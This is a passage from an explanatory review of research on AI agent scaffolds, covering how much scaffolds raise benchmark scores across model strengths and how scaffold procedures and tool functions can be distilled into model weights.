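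Hu and colleagues then ran their own test on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, another benchmark of repairs to real software. Among five Qwen models, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 6 points with the weakest and 2.67 points with the strongest. Among five DeepSeek models, the weakest gained little from OpenCode and those in the middle gained more. The strongest, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 34.3% with OpenCode and 33.7% with mini-SWE-agent. It had plenty of room to improve, since it failed about two thirds of the tasks with either scaffold. For this kind of work, most of what OpenCode provided had become redundant.

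The relationship reversed on ProgramBench, where OpenCode gave weaker models no reliable advantage but raised Qwen3.7-Max's score by 8.80 points and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's by 7.34. The pattern was similar on GitTaskBench, where agents use existing code repositories for practical tasks. Hu and colleagues suggest that fixing a reported bug follows a fairly fixed routine, and that developers may have trained recent models on this kind of task. Writing a large program from scratch requires much more organisation. However, they ran every model with reasoning mode off, and a model that plans in its chain of thought might need less help from a scaffold.

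These results suggest that the uplift on a given task first rises with a model's ability, as the model becomes able to use a complicated scaffold, and then falls, as it becomes able to do the task alone. On harder tasks, uplift would peak at stronger models. If so, uplift can keep shrinking on old benchmarks while scaffolds remain valuable for the hardest work people give agents.

The ARC-AGI-3 results are also evidence against a steady decline in how much scaffolds help as models get stronger. At maximum reasoning effort, retaining reasoning and compacting the history raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 25.0 points and the stronger GPT-6 Astra's by 35.9. The two figures come from different sets of games, so how much more Astra gained is uncertain.

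Yao and colleagues found that models with higher average scores varied less between scaffolds, with a rank correlation of −0.76. Part of this correlation comes from the calculation itself, since a single bad pairing of model and scaffold both lowers the model's average and widens its spread. Without Qwen3.8-27B, the correlation is −0.67. The pattern also depends on how they count success. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score, and its scores, which include partial credit, changed little between scaffolds. But the share of tasks it completed in full ranged from 23.0% under Claude Code to 32.1% under the Hermes scaffold.

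### Redundancy and benchmark ceilings

A scaffold can't add much to a model that already solves nearly every task in a benchmark, even if it would help a great deal on harder ones. One way to allow for this is to divide the uplift by the percentage of tasks the model fails under the minimal scaffold:

net share of failures removed = [S(w, h*) − S(w, h)] / [100 − S(w, h)]

Ye, Lu and colleagues are best known for a training method, but in *Harness-Zero* (2026) they also measured how their scaffolds affected the scores of models they had not trained, on three kinds of task. These include AppWorld, which tests agents on simulated everyday applications, and retrosynthesis, which means working out which chemicals could react to form a given product. An automated process optimised a separate scaffold for each kind of task by studying the failures of Qwen3.5-9B. They then attached the same scaffolds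 to two much stronger models.

| Task and model | Minimal scaffold | Optimised scaffold | Uplift | Net share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld: Qwen3.5-9B | 26.8 | 48.2 | +21.4 | 29% |
| AppWorld: DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 75.0 | 91.1 | +16.1 | 64% |
| AppWorld: GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.4 | 94.6 | −1.8 | negative |
| Retrosynthesis: Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0 | 38.0 | +26.0 | 30% |
| Retrosynthesis: DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 31.0 | 56.0 | +25.0 | 36% |
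| Retrosynthesis: GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.0 | 66.0 | +16.0 | 32% |
| Spreadsheets: Qwen3.5-9B | 31.0 | 39.0 | +8.0 | 12% |
| Spreadsheets: DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 76.0 | 77.0 | +1.0 | 4% |
| Spreadsheets: GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0 | 84.0 | +1.0 | 6% |

GPT-5.6 Sol solved 54 of the 56 AppWorld scenarios with the minimal scaffold, which left only two failures for the fuller scaffold to correct. The 1.8-point drop is a difference of one scenario. So although the uplift on AppWorld seems to vanish as models improve, this result can't show whether the fuller scaffold is redundant.

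In retrosynthesis, a scaffold containing knowledge about chemical reactions and software that checks proposed molecules added 26 points for the weakest of three models and 16 for the strongest. But it removed about a third of each model's failures, so by that measure the strongest model needed it as much as the weakest did.

The spreadsheet scaffold consists mainly of procedures, such as inspecting a workbook before changing it and checking it afterwards. It barely helped the two stronger models, although they still failed 17% to 24% of the tasks. Ye and colleagues also tried having a second copy of the model read the same guidance, review each step before the scaffold carried it out, and rewrite the step if necessary. This raised DeepSeek's score from 76 to 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 83 to 88, so the guidance may not have been redundant for these models.

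Reviewing every step takes many extra model calls, and those calls alone could have produced the gain. To test this, Ye and colleagues ran the reviewer without the guidance, and the scores were 78 and 83. The scaffold's advice therefore still seems to have helped strong models somewhat, while the code that enforced it, which the search had developed for a nine-billion-parameter model, seems to have helped little. These were single runs on 100 tasks, so GPT-5.6 Sol's five-point gain could be partly luck.

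A weak model can also do worse with a complicated scaffold than with a minimal one. Qwen3.5-9B averaged 23.3% across the three kinds of task with the minimal scaffold and 15.9% with Claude Code.

Strong models have more successes for a scaffold to disrupt. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TransHarness*, express the net effect with three quantities. Let p be the share of tasks the agent solves without the change, r the share of its failures that the change corrects, and q the share of its successes that the change breaks. Then

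change in score = (1 − p)r − pq

If an agent already solves a share p of a benchmark's tasks, a change can raise its score by at most 1 − p before it reaches the benchmark ceiling. A change that corrects a share r of the failures and breaks a share q of the successes raises the score only if q is less than r(1 − p)/p. Suppose a change corrects half of the failures. If the agent already solves 50% of the tasks, the change helps as long as it breaks fewer than half of the successes. At 96.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on AppWorld, it has to break fewer than about 2% of them.

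Xia and colleagues compared several automated searches for a better scaffold, using DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on DeepSWE, a set of 113 programming tasks. The base scaffold scored 73.2%. Meta-Harness, the search method that Kim and colleagues used, turned failures into successes in 12.7% of all runs and successes into failures in 16.8%, so the score fell by 4.1 points, even though the new scaffold had gained 2.0 points on the tasks used to develop it. TransHarness, another of the searches, corrected a similar share of runs, 13.0%, but turned only 9.7% from successes into failures, and scored 76.4%. Some runs would change outcome even with the same scaffold, so both kinds of change include some chance.

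The TransHarness scaffold intervenes only when it detects a particular situation, and then prompts the agent to check its decision against the current task's requirements. When Xia and colleagues gave the same advice at the first opportunity, the score was 72.6%. When they kept the timing but replaced the check with a prescribed correction, it was 65.5%, well below the score with no intervention. This gives some support to Sutton's warning about built-in knowledge, but also shows that a scaffold can avoid the problem by leaving the decision to the model.

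The method raised scores by 1.1 to 7.9 points in all twelve comparisons, which covered three models, two benchmarks and several starting scaffolds. Each comparison is weak evidence on its own. The two highest-scoring systems gained 3.2 and 5.6 points, but the 95% confidence intervals for those gains (−2.4 to 8.8 and −1.1 to 12.4) both include zero. The results are more persuasive together because all twelve are gains, though many of the comparisons share the same tasks.

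The starting scores in these experiments also show how minimal scaffolds compare with the products that model developers build for their own models. On DeepSWE, the products scored lower than a minimal scaffold, by 9.7 points for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, 3.2 for GLM-5.3 Flash and 2.4 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, they scored higher than a different minimal scaffold, by 1.1, 4.5 and 5.6 points respectively. A developer who tested the DeepSeek product only on DeepSWE would have removed it and lost its 5.6-point advantage on command-line work.

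## Training a scaffold's procedure into the weights

A developer can also use a helpful scaffold to generate training data. The model gives better answers with the scaffold than alone, so the developer can train the model on those answers to give similar ones without the scaffold. If this works, the model follows the scaffold's procedure unprompted, and the developer can delete the code and instructions that supplied it.

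### From Go to prompts

Christiano's plan to improve a model's answers by decomposition and then distil them back into the model is older than his 2023 post on agents. In the original scheme, called iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question with the help of many copies of a model. The person splits up the question, the copies answer the parts, and the person combines the replies. This is slow, but the result should be better than one copy could manage. A new model then learns to produce similar answers in one call, and the person starts again with copies of the new model. In the notation used earlier, each round looks for weights w' such that

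S(w', h) ≈ S(w, h*)

and then builds a better system around w'.

AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind published in 2017, worked in a similar way. Its network suggested moves and estimated who was winning. A search procedure used the network to look ahead, and usually found better moves than the network's first guesses. Training moved those guesses towards the search's choices. Suppose the network gave a move a probability of 20% and the search raised it to 70%. The next version of the network would rate the move higher before any search, so the next search would start from better guesses. The finished program still searched when it played. Unlike most scaffolded work, Go has rules that settle who won, so training can use the result to correct the search's mistakes.

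With language models, the technique began with prompts. *SkillCore* (Liu, Ai and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Askell and colleagues (2021) and Snell and colleagues (2022), who trained models to behave the same way without certain instructions or examples as they had with them. This method, called context distillation, mostly dealt with single questions and answers. A scaffold is harder to train into the weights because it intervenes repeatedly, and what it adds to the prompt depends on what has happened so far.

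### One model as teacher and student

Zhao and colleagues applied the idea to scaffolds that call the model several times. In their method of May 2026, on-policy harness self-distillation (OPHSD), the student sees only a question x and writes an answer y. The same model also works on x inside the scaffold, which gathers a context c. For the legal scaffold described earlier, c contains the facts of the case, the draft answer, five similar cases with the same charge and five with other charges. The rest is on-policy distillation, with a frozen copy of the original model as a teacher that reads c followed by the student's answer. Training adjusts the student's weights θ to reduce

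L(θ) = average over n of KL( p₀(· | c, y_<n) ‖ p_θ(· | x, y_<n) )

where p₀ is the frozen copy, p_θ is the student and y_<n is the part of the answer before token n. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(v) log[P(v)/Q(v)], summed over all tokens v

Suppose the next word will name the charge. With the similar cases in view, the frozen copy gives "negligent" a probability of 0.6 and "intentional" 0.4. The student, which has only the facts, gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The divergence is 0.6 log(0.6/0.2) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.8), or about 0.38, and it falls to zero as the student's probabilities approach the copy's. (Zhao and colleagues call this "reverse" KL, a name that usually means the student's distribution comes first.)

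They trained Qwen3-8B separately for two classification tasks, with 10,000 examples each. In LawBench, the model has to identify the criminal charges in a case, and its F1 score falls for both missing and unwarranted charges. In the other task, based on US patent records (USPTO), it has to classify a chemical reaction as one of ten types.

| Qwen3-8B | LawBench (F1) | USPTO reaction types (% correct) |
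|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no scaffold | 55.29 | 30.07 |
| Untrained, with scaffold | 60.22 | 79.02 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO), no scaffold | 62.44 | 90.01 |
| Distilled from a copy that sees the correct answer (OPSD), no scaffold | 64.25 | 88.01 |
| Distilled from the scaffold (OPHSD), no scaffold | 69.51 | 90.81 |
| Distilled from the scaffold, scaffold reattached | 68.41 | 83.62 |

Both distilled models beat the scaffold they learned from, with absorbed shares of 288% on LawBench and 124% on USPTO. But ordinary reinforcement learning, which never used the scaffold, reached 90.01 on USPTO, an absorbed share of 122% by the same formula. Little of the chemistry gain can therefore be credited to the scaffold. The scaffold had probably supplied mostly labelled reactions to compare with the new one, and any training on 10,000 labelled reactions supplies those too.

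OPHSD's lead of 0.80 points over reinforcement learning is also too small to trust. Zhao and colleagues tested each model on the evaluation set every 15 steps and reported its best score, which inflates every method's score. OPHSD's lead on LawBench is more convincing, at 7.07 points over reinforcement learning and 5.26 over OPSD.

The trained models picked up the form of the scaffold's reasoning. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o read 40 answers per test that the models wrote without the scaffold, and mark those that cited a specific past case as evidence. By the end of training, 97.5% of the legal answers and 90% of the chemistry answers did so, compared with at most 7.5% after the other kinds of training. The prompts contained no such cases, and GPT-4o judged only whether an answer cited one, not whether the case was real. With the scaffold, a reader could look up the retrieved precedents.

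Reattaching the scaffold lowered both scores. In one LawBench case, a man died of a heart attack after a fight, and the correct charge was negligent homicide. Without the scaffold, the trained model weighed this charge against intentional injury and named both, which earned partial credit. With the scaffold, all five cases retrieved for the draft involved intentional injury. The contrasting cases, which were meant to make the model reconsider, involved trespass, theft and other unrelated crimes. The model dropped negligent homicide and scored zero.

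This is a problem for repeated amplification and distillation, which needs the scaffold to improve each new model. Here the teacher in a second round with the same scaffold would be worse than the student, so somebody would have to design a new scaffold first.

On competition mathematics, Zhao and colleagues used a scaffold in which the model plans a solution before solving the problem. During training, the planner received the reference solution, while the frozen copy of the model that guided the student received only the plan. The trained model solved 69.50% of problems at least once in eight attempts, compared with 66.57% after reinforcement learning and 66.68% after OPSD. Reattaching the scaffold made almost no difference (69.13%). How much of the scaffold's benefit the weights absorbed is unknown, because the untrained model's scores, 25.64% without the scaffold and 43.47% with it, are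 based on one attempt per problem.

The comparison with OPSD, whose frozen copy was given the whole reference solution, suggests that a teacher can have too much information. After about 40 training steps, OPSD's answers became much shorter and its scores fell, probably because a teacher that already has the solution favours answers with little working. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the benefit of planning with a counting problem in which 2 + 8 and 8 + 2 are separate cases. A plan from the scaffold included this distinction. The OPHSD model solved the problem in seven of eight attempts, while the OPSD model counted the pair once and failed every time. However, Zhao and colleagues say that the student received correct supervision on this problem, which comes from a test set, so it is poor evidence of a general habit.

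### Correcting an agent step by step

In question answering, the student needs only text from the scaffold, but an agent's scaffold also determines which actions are possible. A spreadsheet model trained on sessions recorded with the fill_formula tool may keep requesting that tool after the developer has removed it.

Ye and colleagues designed Harness-Zero, published in September 2026, to avoid this. They started with the three scaffolds that their automated search had built for Qwen3.5-9B. The search ran for three rounds. In each round, up to ten agents at a time studied the failed runs and proposed changes. A main agent then combined the changes into one shared scaffold, and the search reran only the tasks that had failed. The search instructions ruled out anything specific to a single task, such as a cell address or an answer.

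The team then rewrote each scaffold as guidance for a reviewer, GPT-5.6 Sol. Specialised tools became instructions for getting the same results with ordinary commands. Code that blocked a risky action became a warning that appeared when the small model proposed that action.

To collect training sessions, they ran Qwen3.5-9B in a minimal scaffold whose only tool was a command line. GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed each step, as in their tests of stronger models, and could replace at most five steps per session. It could not see the correct answer or open the files. Suppose the small model tries to finish a spreadsheet task without checking whether it has overwritten cells the user had filled in. The reviewer replaces the final message with a command that writes and runs a short program to compare the old and new cells. The small model then continues with the program's output.

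The reviewer's instructions required each replacement to read like the small model's own thoughts, as if it had noticed the mistake itself. Supervised fine-tuning then made every accepted step more likely, whichever model had written it. For the final tests, Ye and colleagues removed the specialised scaffold, the guidance and the reviewer.

| Qwen3.5-9B (% of tasks solved) | Spreadsheets | AppWorld | Retrosynthesis | Average |
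|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, minimal scaffold | 31.0 | 26.8 | 12.0 | 23.3 |
| Untrained, specialised scaffold | 39.0 | 48.2 | 38.0 | 41.7 |
| Three separately trained models, minimal scaffold | 44.0 | 58.9 | 30.0 | 44.3 |
| Absorbed share | 163% | 150% | 69% | 114% |
| One jointly trained model, minimal scaffold | 47.0 | 39.3 | 21.0 | 35.8 |
| Absorbed share | 200% | 58% | 35% | 68% |

On average, the separately trained models did better without the specialised scaffolds than the untrained model did with them. But someone would still have to choose among three models for each request, just as with three scaffolds. Training a single model on all the sessions removes that choice. That model improved on every kind of task, but its average stayed below the 41.7% that the untrained model reached with the scaffolds.

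An absorbed share can exceed 100% because the denominator measures only how much the scaffold helped an untrained nine-billion-parameter model. GPT-5.6 Sol could apply the same guidance with more judgement, and the small model also practised on the training tasks. The average lead over the scaffolds is only 2.6 points, and each test had just 100 tasks or, for AppWorld, 56 scenarios. The spreadsheet result is the best supported because two more training runs with different random seeds scored 43% and 49%, also above the scaffold's 39%.

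For retrosynthesis, the absorbed share is (30 − 12)/(38 − 12), or 69%. Ye and colleagues suggest that absorbing the rest of that scaffold's chemical knowledge may take more sessions or broader training in chemistry.

All the trained models still need the command line. They cannot open a workbook without it. Training gave the chemistry model the habit of checking chemical structures, but the model still uses the command line to run RDKit, the program that does the checking.

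### The source of the improvement

GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 49.5% of the text in the accepted steps for spreadsheets, 13.4% for AppWorld and 94.1% for retrosynthesis, so the small model could have improved just by imitating a much stronger one. To test this, Ye and colleagues trained the small model on several other kinds of session.

| Source of the training sessions | Spreadsheets | AppWorld | Retrosynthesis |
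|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 31.0 | 26.8 | 12.0 |
| The small model's own successes, from twice as many attempts | 31.0 | 50.0 | 14.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol working alone | 20.0 | 32.1 | 12.0 |
| The small model, corrected without the scaffold's guidance | 28.0 | 48.2 | 11.0 |
| The small model, corrected with the guidance | 44.0 | 58.9 | 30.0 |

Training the small model to imitate GPT-5.6 Sol's own sessions made it worse at spreadsheets and no better at retrosynthesis. This is the usual weakness of learning from a competent demonstrator. After this training, the small model repeated the same command at least five times in 13.0% of spreadsheet runs and 20.8% of AppWorld runs. With guided corrections, it did so in 0.0% and 1.2% of runs, respectively.

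A higher success rate in the training sessions did not always produce a better model. In retrosynthesis, when the reviewer could see the correct answers, 98.6% of the sessions succeeded, but the model trained on them scored 15%. With the scaffold's guidance and no answers, 59.4% of the sessions succeeded, and the trained model scored 30%. Ye and colleagues think that knowing the answer encouraged shortcuts that did not carry over to other problems.

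They also recorded GPT-5.6 Sol using the specialised scaffold directly. These sessions succeeded more often than the model's sessions without the scaffold, but the student trained on them scored 3%, well below the untrained model. The student kept calling tools that no longer existed, and many runs reached the turn limit.

The AppWorld result owes less to the scaffold. Training on its own successes raised the small model from 26.8% to 50.0%, slightly above the 48.2% it had reached with the specialised scaffold. Guided corrections added another 8.9 points, or five scenarios. Subtracting the gain from self-training before calculating the absorbed share lowers the share from 150% to 42% on AppWorld and from 69% to 62% on retrosynthesis, and leaves it at 163% on spreadsheets. The average falls from 114% to 69%.

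These lower figures measure how much of the improvement required the scaffold as a teacher. They can't show what the model learned, because a model that trains on its own successes may discover the scaffold's procedure by itself.

### From enforced rules to habits

Ye and colleagues also checked whether the trained models did what the scaffolds had made the untrained model do. They wrote programs to detect behaviours such as inspecting a workbook before editing it. For each behaviour, they selected the test tasks on which the untrained model showed it with the specialised scaffold but not with the minimal one. They kept the 28 behaviours that had at least ten such tasks. Without the specialised scaffold, the trained models showed these behaviours on an average of 82.3% of the selected tasks.

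This probably overstates the effect of training. An untrained model may inspect the workbook in some runs and not in others. Ye and colleagues selected tasks on which the untrained model had skipped this step, which set its rate to zero. In a second run, it would probably have inspected the workbook on some of those tasks.

Higher recovery rates also didn't correspond to better scores relative to the scaffold. Average recovery, calculated from the published counts, was about 90% for retrosynthesis, where the trained model did worse than the scaffold, and 58% for AppWorld, where it did better. The chemistry model wrote its molecules in the required standard form on all 73 selected tasks, but a correct procedure could not make up for missing chemical knowledge. The AppWorld model fetched every page of results on only 21 of 53 tasks, so it must have learned other useful things that the detectors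 did not cover.

Training a procedure into the weights also removes any guarantee that the system will follow it. The spreadsheet scaffold contained code to protect cells the user had already filled in. The trained model protected them on 24 of the 26 selected tasks, which is a poor rate for a safeguard. Luo and colleagues warn that losing even a rarely used condition can change which actions a system permits. If every test case passes verification, the test can't show whether the new system would still block an unsafe write, so a developer who wants to remove a safeguard would need to test cases in which it should intervene.

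Zhao and colleagues also warn that a model that has learned a scaffold's reasoning could be misused, because it can apply that reasoning without the safety measures that external workflows usually include.

### Savings in tokens

Ye and colleagues also measured how many tokens their trained models saved by running without the specialised scaffolds.

| Average tokens per task, input and output | Untrained, specialised scaffold | Trained, minimal scaffold | Saving |
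|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets | 533,400 | 231,900 | 57% |
| AppWorld | 344,800 | 253,000 | 27% |
| Retrosynthesis | 127,600 | 17,700 | 86% |

The retrosynthesis model cut costs the most, but its accuracy was 8 points lower, so some users would prefer to pay for the scaffold. On spreadsheets and AppWorld, the trained models were cheaper and more accurate than the scaffolds.

Collecting the training sessions took 1,641 attempts, and GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed every step. When Ye and colleagues used this kind of review on retrosynthesis, each attempt took about 2.4 times as long as without a reviewer. They don't give a total cost for training, so it is unknown how many tasks the trained model would have to do to recover it.

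A cheaper model may not work as the reviewer. When Qwen3.6-35B-A3B reviewed its own retrosynthesis steps with the scaffold's guidance, it scored 36%, compared with 48% when it used the specialised scaffold directly. Without the guidance, its reviews lowered its score from 16% to 12%.

### Skills that a model stops asking for

A developer can also build training data from recordings of past sessions, without running the agent again. Liu and colleagues did this with agent skills, which are packages of instructions and other files that an agent loads when it needs them. They examined 3.35 million sessions in which people had used agents for real work. The agent successfully loaded a skill and then acted in only 3.2% of these sessions, so most users got nothing from the skills available to them.

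SkillCore deletes a skill's instructions from records of an agent's sessions and keeps the work the agent did while following them. Claude Opus 4.8 picked out good sessions in which the agent had followed a broadly useful procedure, such as a method for debugging. It then found the request for the skill, the instructions that came back and any remarks about using them, all of which were deleted. In the edited record, the agent debugs methodically without having read how. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned two models on about 10,000 such sessions.

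They tested the models on 348 partial sessions that stopped just before the original agent loaded a skill. Each model continued the session for up to three turns without the skill's contents, using recorded tool results instead of live ones. Claude Opus 4.8 graded the continuations from 1 to 5. A separate test of 228 sessions measured how often the models called skills they did need, such as instructions for a private company system.

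| Training sessions | Qwen3-8B: change in grade | Qwen3-8B: calls to needed skills | Qwen2.5-72B: change in grade | Qwen2.5-72B: calls to needed skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50.0% | – | 65.4% |
| General skills left in | +0.42 | not given | −0.37 | not given |
| General skills removed | +1.23 | 13.2% | +0.45 | 7.0% |
| Removed, plus 25% as many sessions with needed skills | +1.00 | 52.6% | +0.22 | 65.8% |

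Removing the skills clearly helped. When the models were trained on the same sessions with the skills left in, they requested skills more often, and the larger model received lower grades than before training. The improvement also extended to skills absent from the training data, where Qwen3-8B's new continuations beat its old ones 82.2% of the time, compared with 82.8% overall. So the model seems to have learned a generally better way of working more than the content of particular skills.

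After training only on sessions with the skills removed, both models mostly stopped loading skills that contained information they could not have known. When they did load one, they nearly always chose correctly, so they had forgotten when to load a skill but could still pick the right one. This forgetting would not have shown up on a general coding benchmark, since scores on SWE-bench Verified rose slightly, from 4.2% to 4.4% for the small model and from 43.4% to 44.8% for the large one.

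Adding sessions in which the agent loaded a needed skill fixed the problem but reduced the gains. The abstract of *SkillCore* reports improvements of 54.4% and 24.8% and says that the method preserves the use of needed skills, but those figures come from models trained without the added sessions. With them, the improvements are 42.8% and 7.3%.

The test has other weaknesses. The model that graded the answers had also selected and edited the training data. Liu and colleagues report no grades for the original models with the skills loaded, so we don't know how much of the skills' benefit training put into the weights. Three turns with recorded tool results can't show whether an agent would have finished the job.

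LatentSkill is an intermediate option that converts each written skill into a small set of added weights, which the system loads on demand. This removes the instructions from the prompt, but the system still has to choose the right skill.

### Several agents in one model

Some scaffolds have several models discuss a problem. MAGDi, a method from 2024, trains one smaller model on these discussions, which show what the final answer alone would not: which alternatives the models rejected and why they changed their answers. It represents each discussion as a graph in which the nodes are correct and incorrect reasoning steps and the links show which step responded to which. One part of training teaches the smaller model to produce the text, another teaches it to tell correct steps from incorrect ones, and a third uses the structure of the graph.

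Luo and colleagues argue that it can be enough for the student to learn to compare alternatives and revise a wrong conclusion, without reproducing the discussion word for word. How well this works probably depends on why the discussion helped. If copies of one model improve their answers by checking each other's work, the benefit is mostly procedural and a single copy could learn it. If different models contribute different knowledge, the student has to learn that knowledge too, and Ye and colleagues' retrosynthesis result suggests this is harder. A critic that misses the same errors as the student will still miss them after distillation.

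### Learning the rules of a scaffold that stays

In *Harness Policy Distillation*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models for a scaffold that remains in use. Many scaffolds keep track of which tool calls the agent still has to make and whether it may give its final answer. The model receives only the session history, so it may repeat finished work or try to stop too soon.

To teach the model these rules, Zhu and colleagues replayed recorded sessions through the scaffold and wrote a short "control document" for each step. If a task requires a lookup before the final answer, the document first lists the lookup as pending and the answer as blocked. After the lookup, it lists the lookup as complete and the answer as ready. A frozen copy of the model generated several candidate actions from each document, and software kept only the candidates that matched the recorded session's decision,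 tools and arguments.

The model then trained on three tasks together: choosing the action from the ordinary history, choosing it with the document provided, and writing the document from the history. After training, it gets only the history.

On 583 tool-use tasks under a scaffold called Pi, this raised Qwen3-8B's success rate from 3.09% to 22.98%. The first exercise alone raised it to 20.58%, so most of the gain came from the verified actions. Plain fine-tuning on the recorded actions raised compliance with the scaffold's rules from 19.90% to 55.92%, but it lowered the success rate from 3.09% to 2.06% and the F1 score of the final answers from 26.82 to 2.40.

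OPHSD left the success rate unchanged at 3.09%. Zhu and colleagues were testing a rival method, and its designers might have gotten better results with it. Still, the result suggests that a method that works for single answers may not work for long sequences of tool calls. Zhao and colleagues had not tested OPHSD on interactive agents.

The control documents mattered more on unfamiliar tasks. Zhu and colleagues tested the models, without further training, on 92 cases from another tool-use benchmark. The untrained model and the model trained only on the first exercise each completed 12, while the model trained on all three completed 20.

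Similar training also raised success rates with three other scaffolds, by 9.44 to 18.35 points. Each scaffold needed its own control documents and set of added weights, so a company that switches scaffolds has to rebuild the training data and retrain the model.

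## Training a tool's function into the weights

The chemistry model that Ye and colleagues trained still needed outside software to check its molecules. It is harder to train a model to get the same results without such a tool. The cleanest tests of this are in vision, because researchers can ask a model about the same image with and without a tool.

### What a model learns when it trains with a tool

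A vision-language model takes in images as well as text. Software often shrinks a large photograph before the model processes it, so small details can blur or disappear. A crop-and-zoom tool helps by letting the model write the coordinates of a rectangle and get back an enlarged copy of that part of the original photograph.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, used reinforcement learning to train two small models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, with such a tool. Only Qwen3-VL-8B had some earlier training with it. The team rewarded only correct final answers, and at regular intervals tested each model on six benchmarks with and without the tool.

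The difference between the two scores is the tool's net advantage, G. As in Xia and colleagues' formula for scaffold changes, it depends on how many failures become successes and how many successes become failures. Ma and colleagues also separate the questions on which the model called the tool from those on which the tool was merely available:

G = call gain + schema gain − call harm − schema harm

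The schema, the tool's description in the prompt, can change an answer even if the model never calls the tool. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly without the tool. With the tool available, it corrects 8 of its 40 failures after calling the tool and 2 more without calling it. It loses 3 of its 60 correct answers after a call and 1 without one. G is 8 + 2 − 3 − 1, or 6 points.

To find out where the improvement came from, Ma and colleagues measured how far the tool-free score and G each moved from their starting values throughout training. Changes in G made up 30% of the total movement for Qwen2.5-VL and 22% for Qwen3-VL. The rest, over 70% for both models, was intrinsic, meaning it appeared with the tool switched off. These shares count gains and losses alike. Qwen3-VL improved faster without the tool than with it, so its 22% reflects a shrinking advantage from using the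 tool.

A control experiment suggests that a large intrinsic gain does not mean the model has absorbed the tool's function. When Ma and colleagues repeated the training without the tool, Qwen2.5-VL reached a tool-free accuracy of 64.4%, compared with 63.6% after training with the tool. For Qwen3-VL, the figures were 67.8% and 68.1%. Practice on the questions was enough to produce the improvement, and zooming in during training added almost nothing.

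The models mostly learned how to stop the tool from doing harm. Training reduced the number of correct answers that Qwen2.5-VL lost merely from having the tool's description in its prompt, and the number that Qwen3-VL lost after calling the tool. The gain from calling the tool soon levelled off for Qwen2.5-VL and declined for Qwen3-VL. The team also examined 199 questions that Qwen2.5-VL failed both before and after training, even with the tool available. The model didn't call the tool on 100 of them, though it should have on 82. On the other 99, it cropped the wrong region 52 times and misread a good crop 37 times. An extra reward for correct answers that used the tool led Qwen2.5-VL to call it more often, which rescued more answers but also spoiled more.

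### Evidence the model keeps and evidence it loses

Crop-and-zoom is an unusual tool for a model to absorb because it partly supplies detail that the model never received. In *Tool-to-Self*, Cui, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied three tools, one each for reading text, extracting data from charts and locating objects. They trained copies of the same small model on the same questions, with and without these tools, and ran each version four times.

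The model that trained with tools learned faster and peaked higher, at 0.76 compared with 0.72, but then declined while the other model kept improving. The difference in accuracy with and without tools peaked at 0.064 early in training and fell to 0.036. This drop could mean that the model was learning to do what the tools did, or just that it was getting better at the questions in other ways.

To separate these explanations, Cui and colleagues looked at questions that the original model got wrong on its own but answered correctly when given a tool's output. They measured the fraction of these questions that the tool-trained model could solve without tools but the model trained without tools could not. They call this fraction the internalisation rate.

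They also tested whether the model had received the evidence it needed. Suppose a question asks for the price on a shelf label in a photograph of a shop. A text-reading tool may easily read the digits in the original photograph, but the model's software shrinks the image before the model receives it. The team therefore shrank each image in exactly the same way, enlarged it again and ran the tool on this degraded copy. If the output still led to the right answer, the evidence had survived the shrinking, and the model could in principle learn to read it. If not, the tool had been supplying information missing from the model's input.

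The internalisation rate peaked at about 0.19 and then fell to 0.14 for evidence that survived the shrinking of the image, but stayed at about 0.02 for evidence that the shrinking had discarded. The difference appeared at around the size of one patch, the small square of pixels that the model's image encoder handles as a unit. When Cui and colleagues raised the resolution of the images with lost evidence, the model could learn those questions almost as well as the others.

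This is good evidence for the distinction, but the 0.14 probably overstates how much the model absorbed from the tools. Two separately trained models will disagree on some questions by chance, and the rate counts only the disagreements that favour the tool-trained one. The questions with lost evidence give a poor estimate of this noise, because both models will fail most of them. An effect limited to questions a tool can repair could also be too small to show up in the average scores Ma and colleagues compared.

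### Turning tool results into training text

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for its answer, so the model may or may not learn to do the tool's work itself. In *SpatialCLI*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model directly on its tools' results. The four tools, built on specialist vision models, locate objects, trace their outlines, measure their distance from the camera, and estimate which way an object faces or how the camera moved between two pictures. Their benchmark has 516 questions with six possible answers each, and every question requires at least two kinds of spatial information.

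Qwen3-VL-8B scored 35.3% on this benchmark without tools and 66.5% with them. The team first trained it to use the tools, through supervised fine-tuning on about 2,000 sessions from the much larger Qwen3.5-397B and then reinforcement learning. This raised its score with tools to 91.3% but its score without them only to 40.1%, so learning to use the tools had done little to teach the model to perform their functions itself.

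They then collected about 42,000 successful sessions and made two training views of each. The tool-use view kept the original session, with its tool calls and results. For the tool-free view, Qwen3.5-397B rewrote the session as if the model had seen everything for itself. For a question about which of several teddy bears is farthest away, the session might contain each bear's outline and its distance in metres. Qwen3.5-397B first put each tool result into plain sentences without seeing the correct answer. It then combined the sentences into a line of reasoning that led to the answer, under instructions to add no new facts. The small model learned to write this reasoning from the image and question alone.

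After training on both views, the model scored 72.7% without tools and 91.3% with them. By the formula used for scaffolds, the absorbed share is (72.7 − 35.3)/(66.5 − 35.3), or 120%. This overstates the absorption because the untrained model used the tools badly. The trained model still scored 18.6 points lower without the tools.

The details from the tools seem to have mattered, because training on final answers alone gave a tool-free score of 52.7%, 20 points lower. The small model also can't simply have copied the visual ability of the large one, Qwen3.5-397B, which scored only 40.9% without tools.

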